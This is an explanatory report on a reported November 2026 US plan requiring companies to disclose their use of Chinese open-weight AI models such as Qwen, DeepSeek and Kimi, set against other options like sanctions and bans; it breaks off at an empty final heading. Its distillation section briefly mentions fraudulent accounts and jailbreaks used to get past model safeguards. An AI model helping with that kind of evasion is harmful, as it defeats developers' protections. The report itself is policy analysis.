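# The US plan to make companies disclose their use of Chinese open-weight AI models (November 2026)

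## What is an open-weight model, and how do American companies run Chinese ones?

In November 2026 the Trump administration was considering requiring US companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese AI models. Reuters, in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), reported on 18 November that companies would have to post the information on their websites. The models include Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot AI's Kimi, which American firms have adopted because they cost less than the leading American systems and perform well enough.

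Anyone can download Chinese open-weight models, and an American firm can run them on American machines without dealing with a Chinese company. Airbnb uses Qwen for its customer-service agent, and told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through US-based providers. Another firm might send its customers' messages directly to a server in China, and a third might have bought software that contains a Chinese model without knowing it. All three use Chinese AI, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of what a model is and what its developer provides.

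### Weights, training and distillation

A language model is a very large calculation. A computer splits a text into tokens (each roughly a short word or part of one) and turns them into numbers. It combines these with an enormous set of stored values, called weights, to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, for both input and output.

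Training sets the weights, which start out as random numbers. The developer's computers run the model over a vast body of text, compare each prediction with the token that followed, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more likely. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, and a person could read every weight without knowing what the model would do. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that large language models develop their behaviour in ways that are often unpredictable and hard to explain.

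Some open-weight models are small enough to run on a phone, but others are huge. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). At one byte per weight, that is about 2.8 terabytes, far more than one AI chip can hold in its memory, so a company that wants to run Kimi K3 has to buy or rent a cluster of expensive chips.

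Anyone who has the weights can also change them, for example by fine-tuning. This means training a finished model a little further on a smaller set of examples, such as a company's past customer-service exchanges, so that it does one job better. The result is a derivative model, a term that also covers models made by compressing an existing model or merging several. Derivatives are cheap to make, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) puts the number based on Qwen at more than 100,000 on Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish models.

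Distillation is a different technique, in which a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek did this with its own R1, a model for step-by-step reasoning that it released in January 2025. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by the Stanford researchers Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), describes a set of smaller models, of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that imitate R1's reasoning and cost less to run. DeepSeek built them on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and on Llama 3, from the American company Meta. Some models in circulation were therefore trained first by Meta in the United States and then by DeepSeek on R1's outputs, and it is not obvious which country a disclosure should name for them.

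Distillation requires only a model's answers, so it also works on models whose weights are secret. US officials accuse Chinese developers of copying American models this way. DeepSeek's own terms allow business users to train other models on the outputs they buy (DeepSeek, 2025).

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A closed model is one whose weights stay with its developer. Customers use it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. The developer, or a partner such as a cloud company, runs every request and can cut a customer off. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their leading models this way.

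The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, so anyone can download, adapt and run it. An industry letter defending open weights, which Microsoft (2026) posted in August, concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are difficult to trace.

People often call open-weight models "open source", as Airbnb did in its statement to Reuters. The Open Source Initiative reserves that term for models released with more than their weights. In its comparison, an open-weight release includes the trained values but not the code that produced them, and gives at best a partial account of the training data. By the Initiative's standard, Meta's Llama 2 failed and OLMo, from the American research institute AI2, passed. Meinhardt and colleagues profiled four Chinese model families and list published weights, architecture, code and technical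 reports for them, but no training data. An American company can therefore test how such a model behaves but cannot check what data it was trained on.

Five Chinese developers matter most here. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes Qwen, a family of models in many sizes. DeepSeek is a Hangzhou startup that grew out of a hedge fund and became famous for its R1 model. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup in which Alibaba and Tencent have invested, makes Kimi, which is strong at programming and using software tools. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. It released GLM 5.2 on 13 June 2026, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. MiniMax is another startup of Moonshot's generation.

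### Four routes into an American business

The simplest way to use a Chinese model is through the developer's own service. An employee opens the DeepSeek or Kimi app, or a programmer connects the company's software to the developer's API, and the data goes to the developer. In its privacy policy, DeepSeek (2026) states that it directly collects, processes and stores personal data in China. IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question*, written for privacy professionals with European users in mind, likewise notes that the chatbot sends users' data straight to Chinese servers, with no local company as an intermediary. Moonshot also stores Kimi users' data in mainland China. In Moonshot AI's *Data Usage and Sharing*, it reserves the right to train on their conversations after removing identifying details, unless they ask it not to. Moonshot promises not to train on enterprise data, and Moonshot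 AI's *Data processing & security* extends that promise to anything customers send through the API. These promises about training do not determine where the data is stored.

A company can instead use a US host, either a large cloud company or an inference provider, which is a firm that runs models on its own or rented chips and sells access to them. The host downloads the weights, installs them on its machines and charges customers for use. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can enter this business because the weights are public, and it names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks. The Chinese developer may get a share of the revenue, depending on the model's licence and any contract it has with the host.

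A company that self-hosts downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers, so it needs no outside host and its data never leaves its control. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*, an argument against restricting these models, a company that does this can keep using one version, inspect how the model behaves, fine-tune it, and run it without an internet connection.

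In practice, hosting and self-hosting overlap. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes several ways to run DeepSeek's R1 models on its machines, ranging from picking R1 from Amazon's catalogue to renting a bare computer and installing a distilled version unaided. AWS also explains how a company's administrators can block DeepSeek models across the organisation, but warns that the block does not cover models that staff have imported themselves or run directly on rented computers. A company could therefore be using a Chinese model in one department while its head office believes it has banned them.

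The last route is through another firm's product. Cursor, a popular programming tool from the American company Anysphere, offers a model called Composer 2, which Anysphere built on a version of Kimi. A business that buys Cursor therefore gets a derivative of a Chinese model under an American brand. This case most troubles the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. Their joint report of 20 November 2026 (the House report) warns that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin, and that tracing the results is far harder than finding a piece of foreign telephone equipment. A licence can require disclosure, but the one for Kimi K2, Moonshot's 2025 model, required attribution only from products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly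 revenue, as Meinhardt and colleagues note.

| Route | Where user data goes | Does the Chinese developer earn anything? | Who knows the model's origin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app or API | To the developer; DeepSeek and Moonshot store their own users' data in China | Yes, from paid use | The business, and the developer |
| A US cloud or inference provider | To the provider's servers | Only if the licence or a contract with the provider requires payment | The provider, and the business that chose the model |
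| The company's own servers | It stays on machines the company controls | Usually not, though some licences make large users negotiate | The staff who installed it, and perhaps nobody else |
| A product from another firm | To the seller, or to whoever runs the model for the seller | Depends on how the seller runs the model and under what licence | The seller; the buyer only if the seller discloses it |

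### One message, sent two ways

Suppose a travel company runs its help chat on a DeepSeek model. A customer writes that the host has cancelled, gives a booking number and a phone number, and asks for a refund.

If the travel company uses DeepSeek's own API, its software adds instructions and perhaps the booking record to the customer's message and sends everything to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's computers split the text into tokens, run the model and return a reply, and DeepSeek deducts the fee from the company's balance. The customer sees only the travel company's chat window. DeepSeek's privacy policy does not cover this customer, because it excludes the end users of other firms' applications. DeepSeek's terms for business users make the travel company responsible for explaining how it handles personal information and for having consent, or another legal basis, to pass that information on. Chinese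 law governs any dispute between the two companies, and either can sue in the courts of DeepSeek's home city.

If the company switches to the same model on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, its software sends the same bundle to Amazon. AWS says in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that it keeps models in accounts their developers cannot access, and that the traffic stays inside its own network. Amazon runs the model, returns the reply and bills the company. DeepSeek doesn't see the phone number or any sign that the customer wrote.

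Amazon may keep a copy, however. According to AWS's *Data retention*, how long it keeps the copy and for what purpose depend on the model and the customer's settings. A company can forbid all retention, but Amazon then blocks its requests to any model that requires it. AWS currently requires messages to be kept for possible human review, for up to 30 days, only for three versions of Claude Fable, from the American company Anthropic, so a model's nationality is a poor guide to who stores the data on a US cloud.

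The weights are the same in both cases, so the customer would get much the same reply, including any slant or flaw that training had left in the model. A notice on the travel company's website that it uses a Chinese model would be true both before and after the move. The distinction matters for the disclosure plan because the people who described the plan to Reuters named Airbnb as a company it would cover, and Airbnb says it uses only US providers.

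### Who in Washington can do what

The Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy discussed the plan. The Treasury administers sanctions, which can freeze a foreign company's assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that Chinese AI companies could face sanctions if the government found them guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation. The science office advises the president and coordinates policy across agencies, but has no general power to regulate companies.

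The Commerce Department controls exports and keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that nobody may export US goods and technology to without a licence. Zhipu is on the list. This restricts what Americans may send to Zhipu but does not by itself stop them from downloading what Zhipu has published. The department also includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests Chinese models and publishes the results.

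The House Homeland Security Committee can hold hearings, demand documents and draft bills on matters such as cybersecurity. The House Select Committee on China can investigate and make recommendations, but must leave legislation to other committees. The two committees opened a joint investigation in April 2026 and obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, a delivery company whose co-founder had said that it routes some internal tasks through Kimi. Neither committee can order a company to post a notice on its website. Congress would have to pass a law requiring it, or an agency would have to find the authority in an existing law.

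## What did the Trump administration consider in November 2026?

Almost everything publicly known about the disclosure plan comes from one Reuters story, which other outlets reprinted. The officials involved have not explained the idea in public, so any account has to stay close to what Reuters' sources said.

### The plan as Reuters described it

Three people told Reuters about the discussions at the Treasury and the White House science office. Reuters did not give their names or employers in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. They gave Airbnb as an example of a company that would have to post a notice on its website because it uses Qwen.

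It is not clear how much detail a company would have to post. Airbnb, for example, might only have to say that it uses Chinese AI, or it might also have to name Qwen and Alibaba, explain that the model answers customers' questions, and add that an American company hosts it. Customers worried about their data would learn much more from the detailed notice.

The aim was to discourage companies from relying on Chinese models without imposing new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. Reuters likened this to a "name and shame" campaign, which would let officials keep to their broader stance against regulating AI. On that description, officials hope that having to inform customers will lead some companies to drop Chinese models rather than admit to using them. The plan still conflicts somewhat with the anti-regulation stance, because a legal duty to post a notice is a regulation, though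 a much lighter one than a ban.

Reuters could not tell whether the idea was gaining support inside the administration, or whether it would go through formal rulemaking if it did. In that process, an agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments and then issues a binding text, which tends to take many months. If officials have only discussed an idea, they can drop it without an announcement.

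Three people giving the same account is fairly good evidence that the discussions took place, but much weaker evidence that a rule is coming. People tell reporters about unfinished plans for many reasons, including to stop those plans.

| Question | What Reuters reported | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who is behind it? | The Treasury and the White House science office discussed it | Whether Trump or any senior official supports it |
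| Who must disclose? | US companies "such as Airbnb" | Any threshold for company size or amount of use; whether purely internal use counts |
| Which models count? | Chinese AI models | Whether derivative models count, and after how much retraining they stop counting |
| What about cloud providers? | Nothing | Whether a US company that hosts Chinese models must post a notice, or tell its customers where the models came from |
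| What must the notice contain? | The company's use of Chinese AI, on its own website | The wording, the place on the site, and whether it must name the model, its purpose and its host |
| What is the legal basis? | Nothing; Reuters did not know whether a formal rule would follow | Which law would authorise the requirement, and which agency would issue it |
| What happens to a company that stays silent? | Nothing | Who would check, and what the penalty would be |
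| When would it start? | Nothing | Any date for a draft, a decision or compliance |

### Which companies would the plan cover?

Nobody has said publicly whether companies would have to disclose internal use of Chinese models. DoorDash, which also appears in the Reuters story, uses Kimi for internal tasks, so its customers may never see anything the model writes. The Jerusalem Post's reprint of the story, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, lists DoorDash beside Airbnb in a subheading as a company the plan would cover, but the sources quoted in the text name only Airbnb.

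Anysphere, which SpaceX has bought, is a harder case because its Composer 2 model is derived from Kimi. If the disclosure requirement covered derivatives, Anysphere would have to post a notice, and perhaps so would every business whose programmers use Composer 2 in Cursor. If it didn't, a company could avoid the requirement by slightly fine-tuning a Chinese model and renaming it.

Thomson Reuters, the Canada-based parent company of Reuters, has a similar problem because it uses Qwen. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company had "substantially retrained" the model to meet its standards for safety, accuracy and neutrality, and that it runs the model entirely on its own infrastructure. A rule for "US companies" might not apply to a Canadian group. If it did, Thomson Reuters could argue that the retrained model was no longer simply Alibaba's.

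The federal government has also used a Chinese model. Reuters reported in September 2026 that a government website used an Alibaba model to let visitors search proposed federal regulations, even though the FBI had accused the model's developer of copying Anthropic's technology. A rule that applied only to companies would not cover such a website, and companies would quickly cite the government's own use if it tried to shame them for using Chinese models.

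### How companies, Beijing and Congress responded

Airbnb took no position on the plan in the statement that Reuters quoted, but said that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that its use of US providers keeps its data and operations separate and protected. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that Airbnb sends customers' messages to China, though it would not exempt the company from the plan.

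Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, was the only politician Reuters quoted in reply. He welcomed the deliberations and called disclosure "an important step" in managing potential risks from the spread of Chinese open-weight models. He said risks remain even when US companies run the models on their own infrastructure. His worry therefore extends to the models themselves, which Airbnb's assurance about where the data goes does not address.

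The Chinese Embassy in Washington said that Beijing opposes politicising trade and technology, which would "only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests". It also promised to protect the lawful rights of Chinese businesses. The embassy threatened no specific retaliation, but its response suggests that Beijing would object to a notice even if it stopped short of a ban.

The White House, the Treasury and Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment. Moonshot, DoorDash and SpaceX did not respond immediately. The lack of a response is neither a denial nor a confirmation.

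### Trump's meeting with Xi

The story appeared the day before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Unpunished cases of smuggling Nvidia's AI chips to China had strengthened calls in Washington for a tougher line on Chinese technology, but the White House wanted the meeting to go well.

Bessent's Treasury was discussing how to discourage American companies from using Chinese models while he promoted talks with Beijing about AI safety. On 10 November, ahead of the trip, he gave a speech on AI competition and cooperation with China. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarises his plans for a new dialogue in which the two countries would share methods of testing advanced AI and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The Treasury's two aims are compatible,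 but they help explain why officials would look for a measure that restricted nobody.

Trump and Xi's meeting on 19 November was friendly. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described hand-holding and a brief hug, and reported that Trump spoke of his "very special relationship" with Xi. The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) cites analysts who told Reuters that Trump had gained little from his three meetings with Xi in 2026, while Xi had strengthened his own position.

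The administration was willing to antagonise Beijing over the hardware that Chinese AI developers need. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. But the administration had so far only made accusations and threatened sanctions over the models those developers give away.

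### What Trump and Bessent said on 20 November

Trump returned to Washington on Friday 20 November and held a news conference. He said that he and Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails" on AI, because the United States was leading, China was second and no other country was close. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump blasts Iran over fuel prices* quotes the remark, which gives no details of the guardrails. When a reporter asked whether he would let China buy advanced chips, he did not answer directly. CBS News' *Trump holds White House news conference after meeting Xi and Putin* (2026) points out that Trump has staunchly opposed restrictions on AI at home.

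Trump did threaten American companies on one AI matter, promising "a tremendous tax" on those that build data centres in other countries (Rosenberg, 2026, *10 Top Takeaways From Trump's Wild, Wide-Ranging Friday News Conference*). His dislike of regulation evidently does not stop him from pressuring companies whose choices he thinks are bad for the United States. But neither Rosenberg nor the Jerusalem Post reported him mentioning Chinese models in American products or the disclosure plan.

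On the same day, Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries Reuters' report of the interview. He also said that the United States did not want to cut its economic ties with China. "We just need to de-risk," he said. A notice that discourages companies from using Chinese models without banning them would fit that approach quite well, but Bessent does not make that connection in the report.

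On 15 September, Bessent had pointed to a different remedy. He told Congress that Chinese firms distil American closed models, and that developing more open-source AI in the United States was key to pushing back, according to *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026).

### The House chairmen's appeal

Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked for much the same thing within hours of Trump's return. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that they urged the president to promote cheaper American AI. They wanted the government to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources and to direct agencies to use those developers' products. They thought that agencies' use of the products would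 give private companies more confidence in them.

The House report came out the same day, under the headline *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). In their foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee compare the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecommunications companies. Small and rural American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was affordable and it worked, and Congress later had to pay to have it removed. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) notes that the report cautions American firms against using the models. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the report's main examples, did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment.

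The chairmen's appeal addresses a weakness in the disclosure plan. A notice might make a company uncomfortable about using Qwen, but it does not provide an American model that does the same job at the same price. Moolenaar evidently sees the two measures as complementary, since he welcomed disclosure on Wednesday and asked for cheaper American models on Friday. The House report also recommends ways to find out which models are running and where.

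### Where the plan stands

As of early December 2026, the administration does not appear to have published a draft, confirmed the plan or denied it. No later report seems to show whether the idea gained or lost support after 18 November. Officials have only discussed the idea, and it has not created any new disclosure duty for American companies.

Little more than two weeks of silence is weak evidence that officials have dropped the plan. They chose disclosure partly to avoid angering Beijing, so they might prefer not to announce it just before Trump and Xi meet again, which is due to happen in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that the two leaders' tariff truce and proposed cuts in import duties appear to depend on that meeting.

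The Republicans lost the November midterm elections, so Garbarino and Moolenaar will probably lose their chairmanships in January 2027. Rosenberg reports that Trump is prepared to veto bills from the incoming Democratic majority but has left room for working together in some areas. If the administration decided it needed a new law to require the notices, it would have to persuade Democrats to pass one.

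## Why disclosure and not a ban, sanctions or a blacklist?

Officials had been working on tougher measures for more than a year before they discussed a website notice. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), published on 20 July, describes four of these efforts, all in 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List. That summer it circulated draft rules against Chinese open-weight models under its powers to secure domestic supply chains. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered issuing a public warning. The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its security and accepted liability for any breach. According to Axios, officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all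 four.

*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that an interagency committee approved DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for the US trade blacklist, the Entity List, in 2025. Such an approval normally leads to a listing, but the administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had made no additions to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than ten years, according to a think-tank researcher cited by 齐 (2026) in *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企*.

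### From the April memo to the July threats

In 2026 officials concentrated on distillation. American developers had already complained about it in February, when Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of creating 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using them for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, as The Next Web reported. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale in a memo to federal agencies. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, he said they used coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards).

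Kratsios promised to help American companies detect such campaigns and to look for ways to punish the offenders, but the memo imposed no penalties. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill on the subject in the same week. The bill would authorise sanctions and create a public list of those responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The list would also be a form of naming and shaming, but it would target the developers accused of theft, whereas the disclosure plan targets their American users.

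Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Four days later, Axios reported that momentum for a ban was building again, and attributed this to the new model's strength, fresh fears about cybersecurity, and the departure of officials who had resisted restrictions, such as the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan. Officials then distanced themselves from the report, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

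On 21 July Bessent told Fox Business that the administration supported open-source models but could sanction foreign developers that stole from American companies. He wrote on X that week that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when Chinese firms' covert distillation amounted to theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) interprets this as an attempt to prepare for action against particular Chinese companies without restricting open-weight models in general. Kratsios made the same distinction, calling legitimate distillation vital to open innovation.

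Kratsios made the accusation specific on 22 July, saying that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, on a large scale to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Moonshot denied it. The White House also claimed that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

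In Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, outside researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the distillation claim, and some credited K3's own technical innovations. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, had told O'Brien in April that separating unauthorised distillation from ordinary requests would be like finding needles in an enormous haystack. Anthropic can count suspicious accounts, but showing that the answers they collected were used to train a particular model is much harder, because Moonshot's training data is not public. This matters for sanctions because Bessent had made them depend on a finding of theft.

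### What the stronger tools could reach

*Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported that Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, so officials had made their threats while the model was still available only through Moonshot. Punishing Moonshot after the weights were published might deter the next release, but it could not recall the copies others had downloaded.

An export control can take effect at once on a closed model when the developer controls access to it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) opens with the Commerce Department's order of 12 June to Anthropic, which required a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model such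 as Kimi K3 in this way. Khawam argues that export controls can still work on open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints.

Advanced chips are probably the best chokepoint, because a developer needs them before it has any weights to publish. By August officials were working on a rule to limit China's remote access to chips, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*, and the Commerce Department issued such a rule in November. Once a model is public, the large American companies that host it are the best remaining chokepoint.

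The Entity List doesn't directly control those hosts. It restricts only what Americans send to a listed developer, which requires a licence that is hard to get. The rule itself doesn't cut off American access to the developer's models, although Axios described a listing as effectively doing so. Lawfare notes that Zhipu was already on the list when it released GLM 5.2, which any business can download and run under a permissive licence. A listing would still make it harder for Moonshot to buy American technology, and it might lead cautious lawyers to advise clients against using its models.

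Treasury's blocking sanctions are harsher, because they would also forbid Americans to pay the developer. Businesses could no longer buy access from Moonshot directly, and a US host could not send it a share of revenue. But a company that runs a free copy on its own servers makes no payment that sanctions could block, and the main emergency-powers law exempts informational materials, which might include published weights. Sanctions would also be a drastic step against Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York and whose business extends far beyond Qwen.

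A ban on transactions would apply directly to American users. The Commerce Department's supply-chain powers let it prohibit deals in technology from companies that a foreign adversary controls or can direct. In 2024 it used them to stop Russia's Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so cutting off the vendor was enough. But a downloaded model keeps working without its developer, so officials would have to find the copies. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that this could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

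The effect of each measure therefore depends on how an American business gets the model:

| Route | Entity List | Blocking sanctions | Ban on transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app or API | Does not by itself stop purchases | Stop purchases | Stops purchases |
| A US cloud or inference provider | The host needs a licence to send the developer controlled technology | Stop payments to the developer; the effect on free hosting is unclear | Stops hosting, and officials can check the host's catalogue |
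| The company's own servers | No direct effect on a downloaded copy | Unclear if the company pays the developer nothing | Makes use unlawful, but officials may never find it |
| A product from another firm | No direct effect on the buyer | Stop the seller's payments to the developer, if there are any | Depends on whether the ban covers derivative models |

The executive order on hosting would have made hosts liable for the security of Chinese models without formally banning any. Hosts cannot inspect the data these models were trained on, so many would probably have dropped them rather than guarantee their security.

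A security warning has even less legal force, because companies may ignore it. It works only if their lawyers, insurers or large customers take it seriously. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, predicted in July that agencies would use warnings to deter companies from adopting Chinese models, which he called a forecast, not a recommendation. Will Manidis, a technology entrepreneur, saw hidden protectionism in the effort. Officials would find that charge hard to answer if they warned against every Chinese model because of its origin. They could answer it much more easily if they published tests showing a particular flaw and warned against American models with the same flaw.

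Ball's forecast was close to what one of Axios' sources said was already happening. The source called the process "slower and more durable" than a ban, and said it involved procurement rules, threats to use the Entity List, and public pressure on American companies that use Chinese models. The disclosure plan reported in November would be an example of that pressure. The source's account also suggests that officials were considering indirect methods well before the autumn, and did not turn to disclosure only because sanctions had failed.

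### The industry's case against restriction

On 24 July, 32 technology companies and industry organisations asked policymakers to support open-weight models and avoid premature restrictions. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and OpenAI among the signatories. They argued mainly on economic grounds, saying that businesses can use small, cheap models for routine work, save the most powerful systems for the hardest problems, and depend less on any one supplier. They also argued that the resulting competition among developers, cloud providers and chipmakers lowers costs and spreads the gains from AI beyond a few companies.

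They also argued that restriction could make security worse. Attackers increasingly use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly capable models to simulate attacks and find weaknesses. If everyone relied on a few closed models, a fault in one could affect many users. The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but thought prohibition was the wrong response. They wanted the government to use targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful conduct involving distillation, without restricting ordinary use of the technique.

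These are good arguments for open weights in general, but a less complete defence of Chinese models in particular, because American open-weight models offer the same benefits if they are good and cheap enough. In July, Axios judged the powerful American alternatives "limited at best", so restricting Chinese models would have removed much of the competition the signatories valued, at least in the short term.

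Many signatories had a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open-weight models, whoever developed them, and Huang told Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used", as quoted in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. OpenAI's signature is more surprising, because the company sells closed models that compete with Chinese ones and had accused DeepSeek of distillation. Its signature makes the statement harder to dismiss as lobbying by companies that profit from hosting Chinese models.

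David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, wrote in July that the developers of closed models were already a duopoly by revenue and wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. A source told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. Brockman told Axios that he had not taken part in any conversation with officials about banning Chinese ones. Sacks had nonetheless acknowledged the concern about copying, saying in 2025 that there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

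Tech Policy Press published a criticism of the industry campaign that agreed a ban would be a terrible idea, but argued that open-weight models should still have to meet requirements to reduce foreseeable risks. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, an essay in Just Security, proposes that every model, American or Chinese, be required to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before it can enter the market. This would deal with dangerous models more directly than a notice of their country of origin, but it would also require much more regulation of American developers than the administration appears to want.

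### The hawks' case

Supporters of restriction worry about dependence as well as theft. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the spread of Chinese models to Huawei's rise in telecommunications, arguing that China gives away the weights, sells the technology around them and profits from the resulting dependence. A free model can create dependence because a business builds its software around it and staff learn to work with it. But the business can keep the version it has, and a US host can run it without further help from China. Dependence is therefore greater for companies that regularly need new Chinese versions than for those that need one model to keep doing one job.

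Officials also worry about security. Kimi K3 combined strong programming ability with few safeguards, low cost and weights that anyone could download. But the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly evaluated K3 and reported on 23 July that its cyber abilities were significantly below those of other frontier models. That weakened the case for an emergency ban on K3, though a later model could be more dangerous, and officials could not recall it either.

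The arguments about theft, dependence and security support different remedies. If Moonshot stole from Anthropic, sanctions would at least penalise Moonshot, while a notice on Airbnb's website would do nothing about the theft. If the concern is that a model is dangerous, the remedy is to test it. A notice best suits the worry about dependence, because it discourages American companies from adopting the models.

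By October, companies had also begun to protect themselves. Anthropic limited customers' ability to extract its models' reasoning and banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Anthropic said its measures had cut the amount of extractable reasoning text by 90 to 99 percent. Sacks suggested that such defences could reduce the need for government to intervene. Zhou found that Washington had still not put any Chinese model developer on the Entity List over the distillation claims.

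### How Beijing responded to the threats

Chinese officials rejected the accusations from the start. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called Kratsios's April claims groundless and said they smeared China's AI industry. When Reuters reported in June that Washington had held back its additions to the Entity List, another ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, accused the United States of stretching national security to suppress Chinese companies. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) called the delay "a positive signal" for relations, if the report was true.

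The state-run newspaper was harsher about a possible ban. The experts in Zhang (2026), *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, said Washington feared losing a technological monopoly. They argued that a ban would be hard to enforce and would hurt American companies that benefit from Chinese models. They also warned that a comprehensive blockade would cut technological ties and do more harm than the US government or its market could bear. A state newspaper has an obvious reason to call American restrictions futile, but its experts agreed with Tom's Hardware about enforcement.

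### Why a mild measure appealed

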